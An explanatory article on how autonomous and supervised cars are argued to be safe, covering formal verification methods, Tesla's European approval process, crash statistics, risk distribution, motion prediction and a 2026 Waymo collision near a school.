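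Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, add an emergency plan to the car's ordinary one. The ordinary planning software proposes a comfortable movement based on what other road users will probably do. A checking program then calculates how long the car can follow that movement and still be able to escape safely, whatever lawful movements the others make. The program adds a "fail-safe trajectory" to the end of that stretch, which brings the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable area. The car may carry out a new plan only if both parts pass the check. Otherwise it keeps the emergency plan it already has.

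They tested the method on a BMW 7 Series, in some trials using random steering and acceleration commands as the intended movement. They also measured how often it would have intervened in recorded city traffic, and report that it did not make the car overly cautious. *SanDRA* (2025) applies similar checks to manoeuvres suggested by a large language model. Its guarantee, too, covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules.

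Such methods prove legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines as never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it relies on others following common sense, which they may not do. But drivers also break traffic rules, so Pek and Althoff's guarantee has the same weakness. They reply that their predictions can adjust to a particular road user's misbehaviour, and that after a collision they can show that someone else broke the rules.

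The adjustment may come too late. With a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², a driver doing 50 km/h cannot stop at a red light from less than 21 metres away, and will reach the line within 1.5 seconds. A car approaching on green at the same speed needs 2.5 seconds to stop. It may still avoid the driver by slowing or swerving, but the proof does not establish that it will.

Dropping the assumption that other road users obey the law altogether would bring back the problems of worst-case driving, which *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) also describes. In *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018) use two planners with different assumptions. The main planner is built on the assumption that other drivers will cooperate, for example by letting the car go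 first where the road narrows, and it monitors whether they do. A safety planner runs alongside it to ensure that the car does not cause a collision if they do not cooperate.

### Proofs for whole streams of traffic

Some proofs cover a whole road and assign duties to human drivers as well. Liu, Ma and Kumar (2018), in *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles*, require human drivers on a single lane only to keep a minimum distance that depends on speed. The drivers do not need to know whether the car ahead is automated, so an automated car with a human driver behind it must never need to brake harder than that driver can.

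Braking gently protects the driver behind but requires a longer gap in front. If human drivers brake at 5 m/s² and automated cars at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 90 metres to stop at the human rate and 56 metres at the automated rate. An automated car that limits itself to the human rate must therefore leave about 34 metres more. Liu, Ma and Kumar warn that a provably safe mix of human-driven and automated cars may carry less traffic than human drivers alone, because people increase throughput by following too closely to be safe. To recover some capacity, they let automated cars travel in closely spaced, electronically linked groups.

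*Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) extends the approach to junctions with a system similar to railway interlocking. Automated cars request permission to cross from a central controller by radio, while human drivers follow ordinary traffic lights. Roadside sensors track the human-driven cars, and the light stays amber as long as one of them is too close to stop.

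But the proof assumes that every driver who can stop at a red light does so. This assumption would fail several times an hour at the junction in North Bethesda where detectors counted red-light violations. Longer amber phases would help drivers who misjudge the distance, but not those who are looking at a phone.

### What a car may reasonably expect

Each of these proofs requires someone to decide what behaviour a car may rule out. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addresses this in a technical standard, IEEE 2846, which its working group published in April 2022. The group has since completed an amendment, 2846a-2025. According to an IEEE overview (2022), behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

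The standard describes common situations, such as following another vehicle, meeting oncoming traffic or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each one, it lists the assumptions that developers must at least consider about pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. For example, when the car follows another vehicle, they must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle will brake, which corresponds to b_max in RSS. The overview gives these limits as symbols without values. A companion document from IEEE (2024) recommends ways to choose the values, update them as a situation develops and check the choice.

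The overview cites two regulations as precedents. A German regulation lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and IEEE treats that figure as a boundary for what is foreseeable. In the earlier example, using the German figure as b_max gives a following distance of about 90 metres, twice the roughly 45 metres given by the UN figure.

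The figures for pedestrians vary even more. One study listed by IEEE found that people crossing illegally at junctions moved at 1.8 m/s on average and 4.6 m/s at most. Another source gives a maximum running speed of 12.4 m/s, about the pace of an Olympic sprinter. If the car passing a hidden pedestrian assumed she moved at the average speed, it would have to drive at about 17 km/h. If it assumed 4.6 m/s, no driving speed would meet the condition, because she would reach the car's path before its brakes acted.

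Under IEEE's definition, foreseeable behaviour can be unlawful. Its overview lists allowing for human traffic violations as an attribute of a good safety model, and its junction scenario includes drivers who ignore a signal. Drivers in North Bethesda run red lights at a measurable rate, so a developer could hardly call this unforeseeable there. The standard is therefore broader than legal safety, but it does not specify how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it.

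### Sensors, parameters and blame

A proof about safe distances only helps if the car detects what is in front of it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, nothing can guarantee that the car will obey even the first rule of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect each object. If each system makes a dangerous error once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could then test each system on a manageable amount of recorded driving.

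The reply depends on the two systems' errors being unrelated. Heavy rain can blind a camera and weaken a lidar at the same time. If one in a thousand of the first system's errors coincides with an error by the second, joint failures are about 30 times as frequent as calculated. So redundancy answers the objection only to the extent that tests have shown the systems to fail independently, and such tests need far more data than tests of each system alone.

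A second objection is that the parameters are value judgements in mathematical form. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that setting them means choosing between caution and usable traffic, and they want regulators to make that choice. With an infinite b_max, for instance, a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. The advantage of writing the trade-off down, rather than leaving it inside trained software, is that regulators and courts can inspect a number and change it.

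RSS also forbids a car to brake harder than b_max, because the driver behind relies on that limit. A lower limit protects that driver but increases the risk to anyone in front of the car. If regulators set it at 5 m/s² to keep traffic dense, a car doing 50 km/h would need 19 metres of braking to stop for a child, compared with 12 metres at 8 m/s².

*SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how traffic will move, estimates braking and acceleration limits from recorded movements, partly to make RSS less cautious. Recordings can show how hard people brake and how closely they follow, but not whether driving that way is acceptable. A model fitted to drivers who follow too closely would classify their gaps as normal.

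Recent tests confirm that the standard formulas are cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the safe distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with limits based on physics when it searches for crashes that a better driver could have avoided. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), RSS scored 0.529 at telling dangerous scenes from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own learned model scored 0.793 on the same kind of data. People often follow at distances that RSS classes as dangerous and arrive unharmed. The result does not refute RSS, which specifies when a car must respond rather than how likely a crash is, but it does mean that an RSS alarm alone is a poor measure of risk.

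*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check when determining whether the tested car could have avoided a crash. Its main reference is a model that brakes gradually as danger grows, which is closer to how people brake than a switch between safe and unsafe.

For people outside the car, the most important objection is that a blameless car can still hit them. A pedestrian who is hit after stepping out against a red light is hurt just as badly even if the car responded properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer with the fifth rule, which requires a car to compensate for other people's errors when it can do so without endangering anyone else. But the car plans its evasive action by assuming that the other person will continue as before. If that person stops or turns back, the action may fail, so the rule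 requires the car to try to avoid a collision but cannot guarantee that it will.

They could also reply that their rules prevent more collisions as more road users follow them. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up paper that shares its title with the Swedish policy, adapts RSS to driver assistance, so that a human-driven car brakes early when its driver gets too close to others. The formal guarantee holds only when everyone complies, and driver assistance cannot make a running pedestrian stop. In its white paper on applying the standard to formal models, IEEE accepts that transport will continue to carry some risk. A manufacturer that follows RSS can show that its car kept the agreed distance from the pedestrian, but her survival still depends on the car's speed.

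## The views that an attentive driver or a better crash record is enough

A manufacturer can also accept that its car will sometimes make dangerous mistakes and argue that it is safe enough anyway. Tesla argues this about its driver-assistance systems because it expects an attentive driver to correct the mistakes. Defenders of driverless taxis, which have nobody at the wheel to correct them, argue that the taxis only need to harm fewer people than human drivers do.

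### Two imperfect drivers

The argument for a supervising driver, like Mobileye's argument for two independent sensing systems, is that two fallible detectors are reliable together if they rarely fail at the same time. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and the driver misses one error in 100. Over a million miles, the software makes 100 dangerous errors, the driver corrects 99 of them, and one does harm. The pair is therefore a hundred times as safe as the software alone.

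These figures are only an illustration. The table gives the average distance between harmful events for some other values.

| Software makes a dangerous error once in | Driver misses 1 in 10 | Driver misses 1 in 100 | Driver misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 10,000 miles | 100,000 miles | 1 million miles |
| 10,000 miles | 100,000 miles | 1 million miles | 10 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 million miles | 10 million miles | 100 million miles |

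Safety depends as much on the driver as on the software. If the software becomes ten times better but drivers, having less to correct, become ten times worse at correcting it, the roads are no safer.

The calculation overstates the danger by treating every missed error as harmful, since a car that drifts out of its lane often moves into an empty one. But it also leaves out some danger, because it counts only the software's errors. When a truck approaches a boxed-in car from behind, a supervising driver can do no more than the software.

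Driver supervision does help when the software misjudges a scene, a problem that fail-safe design handles badly. A backup computer with the same training may make the same mistake, but a driver has a good chance of noticing it because they perceive the scene differently and have a lifetime of knowledge about people.

As with the two sensing systems, the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. The exact formula is

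P(harm) = P(software errs) × P(driver misses the error, given that the software errs)

and the last term equals the driver's usual rate of missed hazards only if the software's errors are no harder to catch than other hazards. Low sun and heavy rain make it harder for both cameras and people to see. Suppose that a fifth of the software's errors happen in such conditions, where the driver misses one in 10, and that the driver still misses only one in 100 of the rest. The driver then misses 2.8 per cent of all errors, and harm comes about once in 360,000 miles instead of once in a million. Bad conditions account for only a fifth of the errors but for about 70 per cent of the harm.

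### What Tesla says about the driver

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave an early version of the argument in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), where he explained why the company was selling partial automation before it had a car that could drive itself. He wrote that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was already "significantly safer than a person driving by themselves" when used correctly. Tesla has since made similar claims for its more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. On its safety page, quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), the company says that with FSD engaged "and under your active supervision, your likelihood of being in a collision goes down".

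Tesla also holds the driver responsible. In a statement defending Autopilot, reported in IoT World Today's *Tesla Issues Response Defending Autopilot*, it said that "the driver is in control of the vehicle at all times", has agreed to monitor the system and can switch it off at any moment. It also warns customers "Do not become complacent" on its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

The conditions "when used correctly" and "under your active supervision" greatly narrow the claim. It can be true even if many people use the system incorrectly, and a crash in which the driver was looking at a phone can't refute it. To know whether a system makes roads safer, regulators need to know what happens with the drivers who actually buy it. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) also makes this stronger claim about actual use, referring to "incontrovertible data" that its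 systems are saving lives, although independent researchers dispute the company's crash comparisons.

Tesla adds that supervised systems get better with use. In what Musk called "fleet learning", customers' cars encounter situations that no test programme would include, engineers use the recordings to improve the software, and every car then receives the update. He promised to remove Autopilot's "beta" label once the system was about ten times safer than the average American vehicle. He also expected regulators around the world to want about 6 billion miles of experience before they approved true self-driving. At the 3 million miles a day that Tesla's cars were then recording, reaching that total would have taken five and a half years.

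By November 2025 Tesla's counter for FSD (Supervised) had passed 6.4 billion miles, but the system still required a driver to watch the road. So the mileage alone did not bring the improvement Musk hoped for, or at least did not persuade regulators of it. An update can also introduce a fault, which then spreads to the whole fleet as quickly as a correction would. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that an authority in Europe tests each update before release and can refuse it, which gives some protection against this.

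Tesla's other argument is that a safety system helps more people if more people have it. The company wrote in 2024 that it was "morally indefensible" not to offer its systems to a wider set of consumers. Arithmetic supports the general point. If all cars crash equally often, a system that prevents a tenth of crashes in 30 per cent of cars prevents 3 per cent of all crashes, while one that prevents nine-tenths of crashes in 1 per cent of cars prevents 0.9 per cent. A supervised system can spread quickly because it works in ordinary private cars on almost any road, while driverless taxis have to enter one city at a time.

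Scale also multiplies the errors that drivers miss. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* that roughly 70,000 European users together drive about a million kilometres a day with the system. If the illustrative rates applied to them, the software would make about 62 dangerous errors a day, and drivers would miss about four a week. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one dangerous error a year and miss one in a century, so the system would feel close to perfect to that driver.

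### The Dutch approval and the European vote

Tesla could sell FSD in the United States without prior approval because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. In the European Union, an authority must approve a system in advance. Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of tests and analysis. The approval covers highways and city streets and was Tesla's first in Europe, according to Reuters' *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026).

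The approval falls under UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, and at first applied only in the Netherlands, as Electrek (2026) reported. It also relies on an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, according to Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. That article lets a national authority provisionally admit new technology that existing rules do not allow for. Other member states may recognise the approval or wait for a decision that binds the whole EU.

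RDW approved FSD as driver assistance and insists that a car with FSD is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are available. If a driver does not pay enough attention, the car gives a series of warnings and eventually locks the system for a time.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW says it checked how Tesla had collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics. After the approval, it required monthly instead of yearly safety reports.

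RDW's conclusion is more modest than Tesla's. In April RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and after a parliamentary debate in June it wrote "at least as safe as". Both statements compare FSD with similar products, not with an attentive person driving unaided, although RDW also says that correct use of such systems contributes to road safety. RDW attributes FSD's safety to strict monitoring of the driver. In the redundancy calculation, this means RDW is relying on a low rate of missed errors. Outsiders cannot check what rate it found because it sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

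EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Tesla's supporters had expected a decision on 6 October 2026, but the responsible committee only continued its discussions that day, as it had in June. The next day, Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister supported a fast approval and that Tesla had offered to rename the system. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

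The committee's next meeting is on 15 December. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, which had been one of the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. By then nearly a dozen countries had accepted the Dutch approval. A rejection would invalidate all of these approvals, including the Dutch one.

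Much of the dispute has been about speed. Drivers could set the system to exceed the posted limit by up to 50 per cent, and Sweden's Transport Administration wanted Tesla to remove this ability. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla reduced the maximum excess to 10 per cent and tightened its monitoring of drivers. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the old setting would have allowed 75 km/h and the new one allows 55. A car with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s² needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 24 metres from 55 and 41 metres from 75.

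The speed setting also shows a weakness in the redundancy argument. A driver who has set the car to break the speed limit will not correct it for speeding. The driver helps cause this kind of danger, so the car has no other safeguard against it unless the software blocks such settings.

### The cost of waiting

The case for driverless cars starts with human error. People sometimes drive drunk, fall asleep or look at their phones, and a computer does none of these things. If driverless cars would kill fewer people than the drivers they replace, more people will die each year that their release is delayed to perfect them.

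Musk made the moral argument about driver assistance in 2016. He wrote that Autopilot was already safer than unaided driving, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press". He made the argument again in the European dispute, writing on X that the delay of FSD in France "will result in deaths", according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*. Around 19,400 people died on the EU's roads in 2025, or 53 a day.

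People have argued the same way about driverless cars. In April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, an opinion piece on a Scientific American blog, *To Make Autonomous Vehicles Safe, We Have to Rethink "Autonomous" and "Safe"*, opposed strict standards for every kind of automated vehicle. Its author warned that "unrealistically high standards" would jeopardise the benefits in places where the technology was just becoming viable, such as well-mapped areas with wide streets and clear weather.

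Delaying the release of driverless cars by a year can lead to many more deaths than the cars would have prevented in their first year. Suppose they would prevent only ten American deaths in that year, because there would be so few of them, but would eventually prevent 10,000 a year. If the growth of the fleet and the improvement of the software also start a year later, the delay leads to 10,000 additional deaths over the long run, because the country loses a full year of the final benefit.

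This depends on whether the release date determines when later improvements come. Companies can improve their software with simulations and test drivers before they carry the public, so releasing a year later may delay those improvements by less than a year. An early release can also delay them if a shocking crash leads regulators to stop the whole industry.

Estimates of lives saved also depend on how many vehicles the technology replaces. Tesla told Swedish regulators that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, researchers objected that the figure assumes a Tesla with FSD in place of every American vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles. No regulatory decision could bring about that replacement, whatever FSD's true crash rate is.

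The effect of driverless cars on safety also depends on which drivers they replace. Suppose that impaired drivers do 5 per cent of all driving and are ten times as dangerous as sober, alert ones. If a sober driver's risk is 1, the average risk is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. A driverless car that is 20 per cent safer than average has a risk of 1.16, which is far lower than a drunk driver's but 16 per cent higher than a sober driver's. Such a car would save many lives if it mostly took people home from bars, but would cause some additional deaths if it mostly took sober commuters to work.

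### Where the 94 per cent comes from

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, conducted the survey behind the claim that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes. Its investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. The survey covered only crashes between six in the morning and midnight to which the emergency services had sent an ambulance, so it left out the early hours, when drunk and tired driving is common. The figure that most people quote appears in a short NHTSA summary from 2015.

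For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car crossing into another lane. They then assigned one "critical reason" for that event. They put 94 per cent of crashes down to drivers, about 2 per cent to vehicles and another 2 per cent to the surroundings, such as slippery roads. In the rest the reason was unknown.

NHTSA says that the critical reason is often the last failure in the causal chain and should not be read as the cause of the crash. For example, a driver with worn tyres might enter a bend too fast on a wet night, where the road drains poorly and the warning sign is missing. The investigators would probably record one critical reason, the driver's speed. Replacing the sign or the tyres might have prevented the crash, but neither fault would appear in the total.

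Replacing the driver does not remove the other failures in the chain that leads to a crash, and software can be the last failure, as a person can. Failures to recognise a hazard, for example because of distraction, were the largest group of driver errors in the survey, at about 41 per cent. A computer does not get distracted, but recognising hazards is one of the hardest things for it to do. It may avoid most of the human failures but add new ones.

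The survey also counts only crashes, and people prevent far more crashes than they have. Suppose that for every 100 crashes, drivers avoid a crash in 10,000 other dangerous situations by braking or steering in time. A machine that avoids all 94 of the crashes with a human critical reason, but mishandles one in 100 of the situations that people would have handled, causes 100 new crashes and raises the total from 100 to 106. Nobody knows the real number of near misses, and a good machine may mishandle far fewer than one in 100, but a count of past crashes can't show how many it would mishandle.

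The 94 per cent figure is also not an upper limit on the share of crashes that autonomous cars could prevent, because a car that slows down for ice could avoid a crash that NHTSA's investigators would have attributed to the road. The argument for a better record requires only that the cars actually cause less harm than the drivers they replace, so it does not depend on the figure.

### Who dies matters as well as how many

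Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, accepts that automated cars should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but denies that this is enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he asks readers to imagine that every car in the United States became autonomous tomorrow and that road deaths fell from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims were children on marked crossings in school zones, each hit by an autonomous car that was speeding and had just run a red light.

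Koopman says he does not expect this to happen. He uses the example to show that people care about more than a lower total. He calls such a pattern a "risk hot spot", a group of incidents with something in common, and considers it especially serious when the victims are vulnerable. He also points out that the industry already thinks this way about human drivers. When companies boast that their computers never drive drunk, they single out one kind of death as particularly unacceptable.

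Koopman's argument is partly a prediction that the public would not tolerate these cars. Someone who counts total lives could agree with the prediction and still think the public would be wrong. On this view, the 30,000 people saved each year matter as much as the children killed, even though nobody can identify them, and banning the cars means choosing 40,000 deaths over 10,000. Koopman mentions a related complaint that people would blame the industry for all 10,000 deaths and give it no credit for the lives saved. He calls that rhetoric overly simple and replies that acceptance would depend on the kind of deaths.

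The reply in terms of total lives is stronger than it may look, because everyone is a child at some point. The United States has roughly 54 million school-age children, so each would face a risk of death of about one in 5,000 a year. That is higher than the average American's current risk of about one in 8,500, but it would end when the child left school, while today's risk lasts a lifetime. Over 80 years, today's rate adds up to about a one in 100 chance of dying on the road. In Koopman's scenario the chance would be about one in 400, all of it in childhood. Children who die lose more years of life than the average victim, perhaps twice as many, but that would not cancel a fourfold fall in deaths.

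If the example still seems intolerable, then, part of the reason must be that the cars repeatedly sped through red lights outside schools. Because every death follows the same pattern, engineers would know where to look for the fault, and could slow the cars near schools or keep them away in the meantime. People who count total lives would demand this too, because it would save up to 10,000 more. The two sides disagree only if no remedy is available and the choice is between running the cars as they are and going back to human drivers.

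Another of Koopman's hypothetical cases is a better test of whether it matters who bears the risk. In it, affluent people ride in robotaxis and never die in them, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so pedestrian deaths would rise to about 22,600, but total deaths would still fall by more than 17,000. The risk would not even out over a lifetime in this case, because the benefit goes to people who can pay for a ride and many of the pedestrians put at greater risk will never be able to. A defender of the cars could say that such a large gain would pay for safer crossings and lower speeds, but that helps pedestrians only if somebody makes those changes.

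Supervised cars raise the same issue on a smaller scale. A Tesla driver has agreed to monitor the system in return for its convenience, but a cyclist in the next lane is exposed to the software's errors and the driver's lapses of attention without having agreed to either.

Koopman proposes several minimum requirements and would have a car meet every one, however well it does on the others. It must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group, and must obey the rules of the road except where a reasonable driver would depart from them. Once a car does all this, he sees no reason to wait for perfection. He acknowledges that this approach may at first save "not-quite-as-many lives" as releasing whichever car has the lowest total. Someone who counts only lives would answer that the extra deaths matter just as much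 when the victims belong to no identifiable group.

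## How far pedestrians, cyclists and drivers can be predicted

To drive at a useful speed, an autonomous car has to rule out most of what the people around it could physically do. Supporters of RSS think it can do this with reasonable assumptions, such as a top speed for pedestrians. Critics reply that people often get hurt when someone does what nobody expected. The disagreement depends partly on how well a car can predict what someone will do in the next second or two. A car doing 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second and needs 21 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s².

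### What people can do in one second

Pedestrians can change direction faster than anyone else on the road. An adult walks at about 1.4 m/s and can start, stop or turn round within a step or two. Someone standing 1.5 metres from a car's path can be in front of the car about a second after setting off. The highest speed in one of the studies of illegal crossing listed by IEEE was 4.6 m/s. At that speed, a runner covers the same distance in about a third of a second.

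Most pedestrians give some warning before they cross, such as speeding up towards the kerb, leaning forward, looking for a gap in the traffic or following a friend who is already crossing. But these cues are ambiguous. Someone who looks at an approaching car may be about to cross or about to let it pass, and someone looking at a phone may step out without checking or stay on the kerb. Children are even harder to predict because they may run after a ball or a friend without looking at the traffic.

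A cyclist riding at 18 km/h covers 5 metres in a second and cannot turn round on the spot, but she can swerve. If she accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², she moves 1 metre to the side in the first second. A glance over the shoulder or an outstretched arm may signal a turn. The direction of the front wheel can be misleading, because a cyclist who wants to go left first steers slightly to the right to make the bicycle lean. The best cue is often a hazard ahead of her, such as a pothole or a parked car whose driver may be about to open the door.

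Cyclists also switch between behaving like vehicles and like pedestrians. A rider may wait in the traffic lane at a red light, then mount the pavement and use the pedestrian crossing. Software built on the assumption that cyclists follow lanes will then predict her path wrongly.

A car can make up for some of this uncertainty by leaving more room. Suppose it overtakes the cyclist at 50 km/h with 1.5 metres between them. It is alongside her for about 0.7 seconds, and in that time her swerve takes her only half a metre towards it. If she swerves just before the car draws level, she has more time to reach its path, so the car also needs to move over early. At 30 km/h it is alongside her for about two seconds, long enough for her to cover the 1.5 metres. The slower car would do less damage, but it still has to track her throughout the pass.

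Drivers are easier to predict, because a car cannot move sideways without also moving forwards. In one second, hard braking slows a car from 50 km/h to about 25 km/h, and a car drifting sideways at 1 m/s crosses less than a third of a typical lane. Indicators, brake lights and the angle of the front wheels help show what the driver intends. The best prediction is usually that the driver will stay in the lane at about the same speed.

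This prediction fails when a driver has not noticed a red light. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² starts to slow 32 metres before the stop line, while one who brakes hard at 7 m/s² can wait until 14 metres. For the 1.3 seconds in between, an observer cannot tell a late braker from a driver who has not seen the light. By the time the observer can be sure that the driver will not stop, the driver is one second from the line, and a car approaching on green at the same speed can no longer stop in time.

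### Several futures with probabilities

Engineers call the software that makes these forecasts a motion-prediction model. Its input is a map of the lanes and crossings and the movement of everyone the sensors have tracked, usually over the past second or few seconds. A neural network trained on recorded traffic produces several possible paths for each road user over the next few seconds and gives each path a probability.

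If *x* is what the car has observed and *y* is a person's future path, a common form of the output is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = π₁·*f*₁(*y*) + π₂·*f*₂(*y*) + … + π_K·*f*_K(*y*)

Each *f* describes one kind of future, such as waiting at the kerb. It consists of a central path with some spread around it, because a person never follows a predicted line exactly. The weights π are the probabilities of these futures and add up to 1. *K* is the number of futures, often six.

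A single best guess could describe something that nobody would do. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to stay at the kerb or to be 4 metres into the road after three seconds. The guess with the smallest average squared error puts her 2 metres into the road, where she will be in neither case. A model that predicts both outcomes can let the planning software prepare for each.

Such a model is hard to train because each recording shows only one future, in which the pedestrian either crossed or waited. A common solution is to compare all the model's predicted paths with the real one, adjust only the closest to match it better, and raise that path's probability. Over many similar recordings, the model learns to spread its paths across the different outcomes and to assign them probabilities based on how often they occur. Rare behaviour appears in few recordings, so the model gives it a low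 probability and, if it can output only six paths, may leave it out.

The planning software must then determine how much weight to give the unlikely paths. Suppose the model gives a 2 per cent chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. If the car stopped for everyone in her position, it would make 49 needless stops for each useful one. But if it slows from 50 to 40 km/h as it approaches, its stopping distance falls from 21 metres to about 14. If she steps out when the car is 15 metres away, it can then stop in time, which it could not have done at 50 km/h. Slowing down gives this protection without a certain prediction of whether she will step out.

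The usual way of scoring predictions does not measure this very well. Researchers often take whichever of the six paths came closest to what the person did, and measure how far its end point was from the real one. If a model gives a pedestrian a 1 per cent chance of crossing and she then crosses exactly along the predicted path, the model gets a nearly perfect score, although a car relying on it would hardly have allowed for her.

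Averages also hide rare failures. A model might be off by 0.3 metres in ordinary cases and by 5 metres in the one case in 10,000 when someone does something surprising. Its average error would be 0.3005 metres. Halving the ordinary error would nearly halve that average without making the surprising cases any safer. Testing the surprising cases separately is more useful for safety.

Engineers can also check whether a model's probabilities match how often pedestrians step out. Of 1,000 pedestrians to whom the model gives a 5 per cent chance of stepping out, about 50 should do so. A model can pass this check on average and still fail it near schools, if children step out more often than adults and the training recordings contain few children. It also cannot predict a path for a person whom the sensors have not detected.

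### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and was travelling north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

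The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue by its right rear door, on the side away from the taxi. She went round the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that hid her from the taxi. The taxi braked but hit her with its front, near the right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Official accounts differ about the SUV. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's own investigation, describes it as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in the queue. The difference matters for prediction because a double-parked car outside a school is a stronger sign that someone may be getting out than a car waiting at a stop sign is, although parents in a school queue do let children out.

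Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car has less than a fifth as much kinetic energy at 6 mph as at 14, so the difference could matter for a child. The Robot Report called the comparison hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video of the collision.

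The company did not say how far away the girl was when she came into view, but the distance can be estimated from its figures. If the car braked at 7 m/s² on the dry road after a half-second delay, it travelled 3.8 metres before the brakes acted and another 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. On these assumptions, the girl appeared 7.4 metres ahead and the car hit her 1.2 seconds later. She came from the car's left and it hit her with its right side, so she had almost made it across.

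If the human driver in Waymo's comparison brakes as hard as the car, the 14 mph figure means that the driver starts braking after 0.8 seconds, 0.3 seconds later than the car. This is quick for a person, near the low end of the 0.7 to 2.5 seconds that Shetty and colleagues used. A driver who took 1.5 seconds would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. Waymo's figure therefore looks fair, or even generous, to human drivers, as long as they approach as fast as the taxi did.

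An attentive driver might have approached more slowly. The table shows what would happen at several approach speeds if the girl still appeared 7.4 metres ahead and the car still braked at 7 m/s². If the car would hit her, the table also gives its speed at impact.

| Approach speed | Brakes act after 0.5 s | Brakes act after 0.8 s | Brakes act after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 6 mph | hits her at 14 mph | hits her at 17 mph |
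| 15 mph | stops 0.8 m short | hits her at 9 mph | hits her at 15 mph |
| 13 mph | stops 2.1 m short | stops 0.3 m short | hits her at 13 mph |
| 10 mph | stops 3.7 m short | stops 2.4 m short | reaches her line at 7 mph |

In the last case, the girl would probably have run clear before the car got there. A driver with the reactions that Waymo's comparison implies would have avoided her by approaching at 13 mph. Waymo's software reacted 0.3 seconds faster than that driver, but approaching 4 mph slower would have helped more.

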